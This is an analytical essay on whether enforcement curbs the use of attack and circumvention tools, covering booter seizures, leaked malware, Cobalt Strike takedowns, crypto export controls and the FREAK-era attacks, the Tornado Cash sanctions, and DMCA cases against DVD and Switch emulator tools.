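The booters that returned after the first wave drew 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet attacks recovered, partly because the two largest booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Vu and colleagues say that new, smaller booters made up the difference, and think some customers may also have switched to other types of attack. After the 2018 seizures, by contrast, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

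Website visits are also a poor measure of attacks, because many booters are resellers that connect automatically to a larger booter and sell its attacks as their own. A few busy resellers may account for more attacks than thousands of curious teenagers. Some automated systems kept sending requests to seized addresses for months, apparently because nobody had noticed the booter was gone.

Most visitors to the seized booter sites appear to have been casual users. Police had redirected the sites' web addresses to a warning page, where the researchers could observe the traffic. Three quarters of the visitors tried only one of the seized sites. Just over 2% of visits came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's IP address, and none came through Tor.

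Payment data also suggests that many customers gave up easily. Collier and colleagues cite a study of the booter vDOS, which lost its PayPal accounts, as sellers of spam-advertised goods had lost their banks. Only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the other 89% may have gone to another booter, so this figure measures vDOS's loss of customers rather than the fall in attacks.

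The British police's Google advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds and seem to have deterred new customers. Attacks on British targets began to grow again in August 2018, about two months after the campaign ended. Vu and colleagues report that police in other European countries had mixed results when they tried the same thing.

Enforcement against booters reduced attacks for weeks or months, then lost its effect. Much of the later recovery was displacement, but at least some of the early reduction was real, because the worldwide total also fell.

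### After the leaks of Zeus and Mirai

Police can seize a booter's address, but they have no comparable way to withdraw source code that thousands of people have copied. Zeus was a program for stealing bank passwords, and its author sold it to other criminals until the source code leaked in May 2011. Criminals soon built new versions from it, including Ice IX and Citadel. Microsoft and the FBI disrupted more than a thousand Citadel botnets in June 2013. A year later, police in several countries took control of GameOver Zeus, a related network of at least half a million infected computers. Both operations broke up running networks without removing the code. Zloader, another descendant of Zeus, reappeared in 2023, more than a year after Microsoft seized its web addresses.

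Fear of the police may have led to the release of Mirai's source code. In September 2016, a botnet built by Mirai's creators launched what was reported to be the largest denial-of-service attack up to that time. On 30 September, one of them published the code on HackForums. Collier and colleagues write that the author apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix.

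Three men received probation and 2,500 hours of community service for creating and using the Mirai malware, and they helped the FBI with other cases. But copies of the code were still available, and in 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, whose operators had built on that code, launched some of the largest attacks ever recorded.

These cases show that leaked code survives and that criminals keep developing it. They don't show how many attacks the leaks caused, because some people who used Zeus or Mirai code would otherwise have bought or written something else. The decoy data on booters don't measure this either, because they cover only attacks that bounce off other people's servers, and a Mirai botnet sends most of its traffic directly.

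### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security firms use to imitate an intruder in a client's network. Criminals use pirated copies for real break-ins. In April 2023 the program's owner, Fortra, obtained an American court order against the servers behind these copies, acting with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for health-care organisations. In June 2024 an operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency gave internet companies in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal use of the program. The companies took 593 offline within the week.

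Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It had also seized more than 200 web addresses. Taking down a newly detected server took less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

If the 80% figure is accurate, this is the largest lasting fall in the use of any tool in this section. But Fortra produced the figure, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its product is under control. The police figures are independent and confirm that hosts cooperated, but they cover only one week. A better check would measure use by the same method throughout and include substitutes for Cobalt Strike. Microsoft had reported in August 2022, before the campaign began, that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free alternative. Some of the fall may therefore come from attackers switching tools,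 which they were already doing before the campaign.

The 80% also includes only copies that Fortra could observe. An unused pirated copy would not be counted, and a criminal who hid a server better would look the same as one who had stopped. The figure does not measure how many companies were broken into.

### Services that need upkeep and finished files

Much of a booter's software is as easy to copy as any other. Collier and colleagues found that most operators build their sites from ready-made scripts and source code they find online. If operators needed only software, seizures would have hardly any effect.

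But a booter also needs working servers, attack traffic, a way to collect payments and a stream of new customers. About fifty booters were active at any time, and only the top ten launched significant numbers of attacks. Most of the others resold attacks from the larger ones. One operator said 70% of the site's capacity came from other providers. The larger booters depended on a few people to manage their servers. The work was tedious and risky, and it earned little respect from other hackers. The FBI therefore aimed its 2018 operation at these managers more than at their machines, which are easy to replace. One former manager told the researchers that after the seizures the work was no longer worth the risk.

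*Taking Down Booters*, by Vu's team on Light Blue Touchpaper, describes operators who gave up after the 2022 seizures and offered their source code for sale, so the software outlasted the businesses. A buyer would still have needed servers and customers. Booters have to advertise to strangers, so police can find them the same way customers do and can target each new address.

Upkeep also explains why pirated Cobalt Strike was easier to suppress than you would expect of a copied file. The criminals have the program, but they need an online server to control a break-in, and a hosting company can switch that server off. They can start another, so the pressure works only while someone keeps looking for new servers. Fortra and its partners had a reason to keep looking for years, whereas the police acted against booters in waves months or years apart.

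A finished file that runs entirely on its owner's computer has none of these weak points, because it needs no host or payment service and people can share it with friends without advertising. The law can still punish people for having or sharing it, but police have to find them one by one.

Most attack tools need regular updates because their targets change. Security companies learn to recognise malware, and software makers repair the flaws it exploits, so a copy of Zeus from 2011 would achieve little today without updates. Its descendants lasted because criminals kept rewriting them. A file whose usefulness doesn't depend on an opponent's defences, such as an AI model modified to produce forbidden images, can keep working for years without maintenance.

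## Can one state hold back cryptographic software?

A well-made encryption program can protect messages for decades with little maintenance. Until 2000 the United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners while leaving Americans free to use it. In 2022 it imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hid the trail of cryptocurrency payments and that nobody could switch off.

### What the export controls were for

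Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a very large number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

American law listed encryption products alongside weapons, and until 1983 a company needed a separate State Department licence for every export. From 1992, companies could sell mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits abroad under the Commerce Department's milder rules. Banks and the foreign branches of American firms could usually get stronger products. The controls never applied to sales within the United States.

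The most careful assessment from that time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its committee, which included lawyers, computer scientists and people from the intelligence agencies, concluded that the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic. The other was to let the government watch and influence what American companies were developing, because a company had to explain its product to get a licence. As a means of delay, the policy failed only if foreigners in general took up strong encryption as early as they would have without the controls, even if some foreigners already had it.

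The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, a French researcher used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message sent with Netscape's browser in eight days. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 machine. Export versions therefore gave customers little protection against anyone with a moderate budget, let alone against American intelligence.

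### PGP and the end of the controls

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and volunteers abroad helped write the next version, which had 128-bit keys. American customs officials investigated Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a licence, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. American export controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters legally took the source code of a newer version to Europe on paper, scanned it and published it.

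Encrypted email remained uncommon, however, even though the software was free. Users had to install the program, create and exchange keys, and find correspondents who had done the same, and most people never did.

In late 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the police to recover keys. The government dropped that condition two years later, and in January 2000 it let them export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Software companies had lobbied hard for this, and two academics, Bernstein and Junger, were arguing in court that source code was protected speech.

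### What the product surveys counted

Opponents of the controls relied heavily on lists of foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, identified 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier version had found in December 1997. The researchers looked for products by posting requests on mailing lists, reading trade magazines and searching the web.

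At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, counted as strong because they used one of five algorithms with long keys. Many of the others used the older 56-bit standard, which a purpose-built machine had broken in 1998.

However, a strong algorithm does not make a product secure. The National Research Council's committee read brochures and manuals for some foreign products on an earlier version of the list. One British program accepted keys of a single character, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The compilers of that version had obtained working copies of fewer than 10% of the products on it. The committee had no reason to think comparable American products were better.

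Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, based on products that a Network Associates laboratory had bought or downloaded. Two of the five authors worked at that laboratory, and Network Associates then owned PGP. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, helped fund the survey. These interests are a reason for caution about the judgement of quality, but they matter less for the count because the survey lists the products.

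In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the earlier survey when American and British officials were seeking access to encrypted data. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Of these foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. The drop from 805 foreign products to 546 does not mean that encryption had become scarcer, because neither survey was complete and very few products appeared in both. The researchers relied on each product's advertising for information about its strength.

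They also described how easily other developers can continue a project, or a company can move to another country. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a program for encrypting disks, abandoned it in 2014, but at least three projects based on its code continued, one each in France, Germany and Tanzania. Also in 2014, the encryption company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland.

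The two surveys show that a determined user had plenty of choice, but they counted products and did not measure how many people used each one. Schneier and colleagues write that the most widely used products were American, so a law that reached only American companies would still have affected most users. They expected that smart criminals would switch to foreign products and that only those who were "too lazy to switch" or did not know about the weakness would be caught.

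They also claim the 1999 survey showed that the controls "did nothing to reduce their availability". A count made while the controls were in force cannot show this, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without them. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign products by keeping American competitors out. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory panel on the German company Brokat, which won its first customers by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software.

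Brokat is a clear case of displacement, since the business went to a foreign supplier and the banks still got their encryption. But they had to buy it from a specialist, years after PGP had become available for free. A bank would pay for that, while an ordinary person using the same browser would probably have kept its weak encryption.

### Most people took the easiest version

Many Americans used weak encryption even though strong encryption was legal in the United States. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with strong encryption but offered only a 40-bit version as a download, because foreigners could download it too. The National Research Council reported that far more Americans used the weaker download because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship a new version of Windows NT with a 40-bit encryption module worldwide. American customers could replace the module with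 a stronger one, but the council's committee expected that many would not.

American information technology companies had good reason to sell everyone the weak version. They made about half of their sales abroad, and although writing a second version of a program cost relatively little, marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. The export law therefore also lowered the security of domestic users, whom it was not supposed to affect.

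Weak defaults are also the best evidence that the controls delayed the use of strong encryption abroad. The committee thought the controls had this effect because they clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found no foreign company that did. Most foreign products were separate security programs, which people used less because they were less convenient. Large companies also hesitated to rely on free programs from the internet that no established vendor supported.

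The committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It also gave a reason to doubt this, since Americans could legally buy any encryption they liked but used little of it. If they did not bother, lack of interest must explain part of the low use abroad. The comparison is imperfect because the controls had weakened American products too. But most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than a decade after the government relaxed the controls, which also suggests that demand was weak.

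Nobody has measured how long the delay lasted, and it did not affect everyone. The committee noted that major powers used encryption of their own design, some of it practically unbreakable. It added that hostile states, the most important targets of American intelligence, were also the most likely to pirate American software. The controls therefore probably helped the intelligence agencies most to monitor ordinary businesses and individuals abroad, who used whatever software came with their computers.

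### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The weak versions caused problems long after the controls had ended. In the 1990s, the designers of the system that secures web connections had to let strong American browsers and weak exported ones use the same servers. They had the browser and server negotiate the encryption at the start of each connection, and included "export-grade" options with deliberately short keys. Many servers still accepted these options in 2015, although modern browsers no longer requested them.

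In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works as follows:

1. A browser asks for a strong connection. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key for RSA, a method in which secure keys are much longer than that.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key even though it did not ask for one.
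4. The attacker works out the matching secret key and can then read or alter the traffic.

*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that working out such a key cost about $100. Versions of Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome had the error.

Logjam, published two months later, has the same effect but exploits the design of the negotiation itself, so even a browser without programming errors was at risk. It attacks Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, which relies on a large prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that more than 92% of the vulnerable servers used one of just two 512-bit primes. After a week of computation for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016 and used export-grade options in an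 even older version of the system, from 1995.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to see which servers were vulnerable to FREAK. The table shows their results alongside those for the other two attacks. A "trusted" server has a security certificate that browsers accept.

| Attack | Servers scanned | Vulnerable at first | Vulnerable later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Trusted | 36.7% (3 March 2015) | 6.5% a week later, 1.8% in March 2016 |
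| FREAK | All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% a week later |
| FREAK | Million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% a week later |
| Logjam | Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% (March 2015) | – |
| DROWN | Trusted | 22% (1 March 2016) | 16% on 26 March |
| DROWN | All secure web servers | 33% | 28% on 26 March |

Adrian and colleagues give two figures for the share of trusted servers vulnerable to Logjam, 3.4% and 4.9%. DROWN exploits SSLv2, an old version of the encryption protocol. Only 17% of all secure web servers still supported SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable to DROWN because many shared a key with a server that supported it.

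These scans measured how many servers were open to attack, not how many attacks took place. A FREAK attack also needed a vulnerable browser and an attacker on the network between the browser and the server. In the days after the announcement, about 18% of page loads on the researchers' test site came from vulnerable browsers, though visitors to such a site are not typical users.

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls before engineers drafted the system's third version in the mid-1990s. The argument is convincing about the origin of the weak keys, but the law was not the only cause of FREAK. Server operators had fifteen years after the controls ended to turn off the export options, and browser makers introduced the programming errors.

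The leftover options also show how widely companies obeyed the controls. More than a third of trusted servers still had a feature that existed only to satisfy a rule abandoned in 2000. Unlike PGP's users, the companies that built the web had followed that rule, and this harmed people who had never tried to evade anything.

### Sanctions on a program nobody could switch off

The export controls applied mainly to companies that sold products, but no company could withdraw Tornado Cash from use. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency payments that thousands of computers maintain. Anyone can see which address paid which. To hide the link between two addresses, a user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address. The user provides a mathematical proof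 of having made a deposit, but the proof does not reveal which deposit it was. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, any withdrawal could belong to any of them.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury placed Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from using it. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. Within days, the program's website went offline and Dutch authorities arrested one of its developers, but the smart contracts kept running.

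Researchers could count every transaction before and after the sanctions, because the ledger is public. Their estimates of the fall range from 68% to 97%:

- Money coming in fell by 68% in the first 30 days, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.
- Transactions on Ethereum fell by about 72%, as Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found in a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
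- Daily deposits fell by about 83%, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022).
- Weekly transactions on Ethereum and two smaller networks fell by more than 90% within a month, according to Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*.
- Average daily transactions with the main version of the program fell by 97%, according to Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*.

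The figures differ because the researchers counted different things over different periods. None of them had a similar service unaffected by the sanctions for comparison, and use of such services had already peaked in April 2022. But use fell abruptly on all three networks in the week of the sanctions, so another explanation is unlikely.

The fall also reached well beyond the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues found almost the same percentage fall on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to American companies, as on Ethereum. They attribute this to the major wallets, the programs people use to hold and send cryptocurrency, which apply the same compliance checks on every network. Wallets blocked Tornado Cash's web page or displayed warnings, and some services that pass transactions to the networks refused to handle those from Tornado Cash. Besides the American sanctions,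 the Dutch arrest probably frightened users and developers too.

### How far the network cooperated

Blocking was less complete on the ledger itself. Ethereum adds transactions to its ledger in batches called blocks. Ethermine, a large group of miners, stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions. But Brownworth and colleagues found that the weekly share of blocks containing these transactions generally rose afterwards. Any delays to the transactions lasted only seconds.

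This changed after a federal court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Large builders began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. Builders do not seem to have included these transactions for the money, since blocks containing them earned lower fees. If those two builders had also stopped, Tornado Cash would have become considerably slower to use. Although nobody owned the program, it had come to depend heavily on a few companies that governments could pressure.

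Tornado Cash was also unusually vulnerable to losing users, because each person who leaves makes the remaining ones easier to identify. An encrypted file, by contrast, is just as safe if nobody else uses the same program. The blockchain also shows when money has passed through Tornado Cash, and an exchange may refuse it. The sanctions therefore probably reduced use more than a similar ban on an ordinary downloaded program would.

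### Who left and who stayed

The people who left seem to have been mostly lawful users. Wu and Bear report that the share of depositors who had received their money from a cryptocurrency exchange, which normally checks its customers' identity, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to less than 3% afterwards. The share whose money came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%. People who avoid exchanges are harder for the police to trace, though an unknown owner is not necessarily a criminal.

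Wu and Bear cite an estimate that about 70% of the money passing through Tornado Cash before the sanctions was not illicit. If all the lawful users had left and every criminal had stayed, the money coming in would have fallen by about 70%, close to Chainalysis's 68%. The overall fall could therefore have happened without any reduction in money laundering. Some criminals did leave, however, so it does not prove that there was no reduction. They moved first to other mixing services, which governments then sanctioned or seized, and later to exchanges without a central operator and services that transfer money between networks.

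Wu and Bear also cite a study that found that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned such services by then, unless less sophisticated criminals carry out most attacks. Because the study counted incidents, it doesn't show how much money was laundered. Still, Tornado Cash is the strongest evidence so far that a ban can drive away harmless users while many harmful ones remain.

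Some users switched to other programs. Average daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy programs were 48% lower during the sanctions than before them, a much smaller fall than for Tornado Cash alone. A rival called Railgun grew from 13% of these transactions in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. In 2023 it began rejecting deposits that matched lists of stolen and sanctioned money. For users who moved there, the result was better than the Treasury could have expected from a simple ban, because they kept their privacy in a service that tries to exclude criminals. Researchers cannot see transfers outside the public ledgers, so the total shift may be larger.

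Researchers disagree about how much money stayed in Tornado Cash. Cristodaro and colleagues write that its Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that the amount held rose above its earlier level in all but the largest pool, and Wu and Bear report that deposits continued to exceed withdrawals. Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals also cast doubt on their claim, because subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each Ethereum pool leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, about a quarter less than the roughly 200,000 they report from before the sanctions. Far fewer people used Tornado Cash, but those who remained could still hide among many old deposits.

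### After the sanctions ended

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property", so the Treasury had no power to sanction them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. If only the sanctions had been keeping people away, use should have recovered. Cristodaro and colleagues found no substantial recovery by 19 June 2025, when their data end.

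Three months is a short time, and legal risk remained. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmission business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. Former users also had less reason to return, because many had settled on Railgun and Tornado Cash now offered fewer users to hide among. The sanctions may therefore have changed users' habits in ways that lifting them could not quickly reverse.

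Harrison (2026), in *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning*, reports that Tornado Cash held about $460 million in early December 2026, slightly more than the roughly $445 million it held shortly before the sanctions. These values depend on the price of ether, so they show only that the pools were still large.

On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, warned that AI-driven advances in mathematics had made part of Tornado Cash's cryptography insecure. An attacker might soon be able to forge a proof and withdraw other people's deposits. By the next day, users had withdrawn $28.5 million, about 6% of the total. Chainalysis called it the largest and most sustained outflow since the 2022 sanctions. The developers had made the contracts impossible to change, which prevented any government from shutting them down but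 also means nobody can repair them.

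## Do bans on circumvention tools stop ordinary users?

American export controls weakened the encryption of people who had never heard of the controls, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. Demand for circumvention tools is stronger. Someone who has bought a film or a game may want to copy it or play it on another machine, and a free program that removes the digital lock is usually available online.

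### One law with separate bans on acts and tools

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans both breaking access locks and supplying tools for it. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or its seller markets it for circumvention. Digital Law Online, in *The Trafficking Provisions*, suggests that limiting the supply of tools may prevent more circumvention than suing large numbers of users.

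The ban on tools took effect at once, while the ban on circumvention itself started two years later and allows exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, exempts users of certain kinds of works if the ban hinders their lawful uses. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the conditions are met.

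These exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock, and the statute explicitly bars anyone from using them as a defence in a case about tools. A farmer may therefore break the lock on a tractor's software to repair the tractor, but a company may not sell the farmer a program that breaks the lock. Libraries may likewise open a locked work to decide whether to buy it, but may not make or supply the tool for doing so. The law's permanent exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together do let people develop tools for those purposes and share them within limits.

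### DVDs, a secret number and YouTube

In October 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen published DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. Eight film studios sued the American hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted it. The ban on circumvention itself was not yet in force, so the case concerned only the supply of circumvention tools. The defendants argued that programmers needed DeCSS to build a DVD player for the free operating system Linux, but the court in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* held that the program's primary purpose was circumvention. It ordered the magazine to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. An appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to the order.

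The order could not reach the many people who already had DeCSS, some of whom printed the code on T-shirts in protest. Programmers later wrote a better replacement, libdvdcss, which is still free to download. The popular video player VLC, from the same project, includes it. Some other programs do not include it. HandBrake, for example, can convert a protected DVD only if the user finds and installs libdvdcss separately.

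321 Studios, a company in Missouri, sold a much easier product called DVD X Copy, which came in a box from ordinary shops and copied a film in a few clicks. The company said it had sold about a million copies of its software. In February 2004 a federal court in California ordered 321 Studios to stop selling DVD X Copy, although many customers only wanted backups of their own discs. The company removed the unlocking component, and buyers could replace it with a free program from the internet, but 321 Studios closed that August.

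Its closure took DVD-copying software off American shelves but did not end sales. SlySoft, a company in Antigua, sold a similar program called AnyDVD over the internet until 2016, and some of its developers then continued under another name. Although American law forbade companies to sell such programs, anyone with a payment card could buy a polished one for more than a decade.

The next dispute was over a 16-byte key that helped unlock high-definition discs. A hacker worked it out in February 2007, and AACS, the consortium behind the lock, sent legal demands to websites that had published it. When the news site Digg deleted posts containing the key on 1 May, its users reposted it widely. Google found about 9,400 pages with the key that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

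Most of these pages were protests, and viewers could not use the number without software that could apply it. The consortium had more success when it changed the key, because the old one could not unlock discs released from late May. But hackers had published the new key by the end of the month.

In October 2020 the American record industry's trade association told GitHub, the largest website for sharing program code, that youtube-dl violated section 1201. Youtube-dl is a free program, run by typing commands, that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. GitHub removed the project and 17 copies but restored it 24 days later, after concluding that the program did not break a lock. The takedown was too short to show what a lasting ban would do. A more active version, yt-dlp, has since largely replaced youtube-dl, and in September 2026 the record companies' international body, IFPI, asked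 the European Union to put yt-dlp on its piracy watch list.

### Nintendo and the Switch emulators

An emulator lets one kind of machine run software written for another. Yuzu and Ryujinx ran games for Nintendo's Switch console on ordinary computers. Nintendo encrypts those games, so the emulators needed copies of its secret keys.

Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, in February 2024. According to the law firm WSGR, Nintendo's main example was a *Legend of Zelda* game that people could play on Yuzu a week and a half before its release. Nintendo alleged that people had illegally downloaded the game more than a million times in that period, and put the lost sales at more than $60 million. That is about $60 per download, which would be accurate only if nearly everyone who downloaded the game would otherwise have bought it. The figure also includes downloads by people who would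 have played the game on modified consoles rather than Yuzu.

Tropic Haze settled Nintendo's lawsuit within about a week. The judgment in *Nintendo of America Inc. v. Tropic Haze LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, 2024) awarded Nintendo $2.4 million and ordered the company to stop distributing the Yuzu emulator, surrender its web address and delete its copies. The order binds the company, its members and anyone acting in concert with them worldwide, but not strangers who had already downloaded the code. Both sides had asked for the judgment, so nobody argued in court that an emulator might not be a circumvention tool.

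Ryujinx ended without a lawsuit. According to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary* (2025), Nintendo offered the project's lead developer an agreement in September 2024, and the developer accepted and left. Nintendo took over the project's web addresses that November.

Nintendo then pursued the copies. Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wipes out 400 more Switch emulator repositories on GitHub* (2026) reports that GitHub removed 8,535 copies of Yuzu after one notice in May 2024. It removed 4,351 copies of Ryujinx after two notices in February 2025, and another 401 emulator copies after seven notices in August 2026. Of those 401, 311 were copies of Suyu, a successor to Yuzu. A few notices could remove so many copies because GitHub can take down all of a project's linked copies together if there are more than 100 and the complainant says that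 most of them break the law.

The falling totals do not measure a fall in use. Copying a project on GitHub takes one click, and many people do it without running or changing the program. The takedowns also covered different emulators. PC Gamer's *Nintendo keeps playing DMCA whack-a-mole with Yuzu Switch emulator copies on Github* notes that some fans had backed up Yuzu's code on other hosting services before the first big takedown.

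Indie-Games.eu (2026) reported that the lead developers of two of the successors, Ryubing and Citron, had stopped work after a further round of notices in February 2026. Other volunteers continued Ryubing but planned only basic maintenance.

Eden, a descendant of Yuzu, appeared on Google's app store in September 2025 and was gone within two weeks (Android Authority, *Nintendo Switch emulator Eden is now available on the Google Play Store*, 2025). Its developers kept working on it, and their January 2026 release made *Metroid Prime 4*, a game that came out 21 months after Yuzu closed, run better. When Nintendo sent its February notices, the team published a new version on GitHub within days, according to Kotaku.

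GitHub removed Eden anyway, and the developers moved it to their own server. In March, the main download link there still pointed to the deleted GitHub page, though people who looked around could find working versions, according to Android Authority's *Switch emulator Eden is surviving life after Nintendo kicked it off GitHub* (2026). The developers asked for donations because running the server could become expensive. Eden was still available in August, according to Gangwar's *Nintendo just went nuclear on Switch emulators (again)* (2026). A keen user would be able to find a working version, but someone browsing an app store would never come across Eden.

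Nintendo and American prosecutors pursued Team-Xecuter, a group that sold chips for bypassing the Switch's security checks. One member, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison and had a $10 million civil judgment entered against him. Van der Sar writes in *Nintendo Targets Picofly Switch Modchip Firmware in GitHub DMCA Takedown* that the group effectively shut down but compatible chips remained available. One of them, Picofly, consists of free software on a general-purpose circuit board. In November 2026, GitHub disabled 144 copies of the Picofly software at Nintendo's request, but several other copies stayed online, possibly including the original.

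### What shrinks when the code survives

The code survived in all of these cases, and people often describe a pattern in which code survives while shops, polished products and active development shrink. But the code's survival is partly why these cases became famous. If an author deleted a tool after one lawyer's letter, before anyone had copied it, nobody would know to write about it.

Shops and app stores quickly dropped the tools because they have a lot to lose and gain little from any one product. That made the tools harder for ordinary people to find, but polished products remained available as long as someone was willing to sell them from a country like Antigua.

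Citron lost its lead developer and Ryubing's development slowed, but Eden and yt-dlp kept improving. Losing developers may matter less than it seems, because Yuzu and Ryujinx were already mature when they closed (Harper, 2026, *Nintendo Goes Nuclear On Switch Emulators With 400+ GitHub Takedowns*). An old copy still runs the games it ran in 2024. Its owner needs updates mainly for new Switch games, which have become rarer since Nintendo replaced the console in 2025.

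None of this measures how many people use the tools. Nobody published a reliable count of DeCSS users before and after the court order, or of people playing Switch games on emulators.

### What British users did when sites were blocked

Few studies directly examine how bans on circumvention tools affect users. Economists have studied what people do when piracy sites become harder to reach, but their findings concern access to copied works, not tools. The difference matters because visitors to these sites seldom need a circumvention tool; someone else has already removed the copy protection.

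*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed of these studies. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Users could still reach pirated films through other sites or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

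The blocks applied to almost everyone in Britain, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with those who had rarely or never done so. If the blocks changed behaviour, the change should have been largest among the frequent visitors. The data came from people who had let a market research company record their browsing, including 24,620 people for the 2014 blocks. For the earlier blocks, the company released only averages for ten groups of users.

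The table gives the estimated change for each extra monthly visit that a person had made to the blocked sites beforehand.

| Sites blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Torrent sites +0.2% | +1.1% | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | File-hosting sites −1.4%, no fall at torrent sites | +4.6% | +1.3% |
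| 53 sites, 2014 | −1.2% | No clear change | +1.0% |

The 2014 estimate means that someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month made about 10% more visits to services such as Netflix than they otherwise would have. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the two larger waves of blocking increased affected users' visits by 7% to 12% overall. They attribute the difference from 2012 to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Most users knew an alternative to The Pirate Bay, but fewer knew a trustworthy one after dozens of sites were blocked.

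Before the 2014 blocks, about 4% of the panel made roughly 70% of all visits to the 53 sites. These heavy users, who might seem the most likely to evade a block, cut their visits to the blocked sites by 82% and to other piracy sites by more than half. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. Danaher and colleagues also warn that they probably overestimate the fall at other piracy sites, where visits were already declining. Still, there is no sign in these figures that heavy users moved elsewhere.

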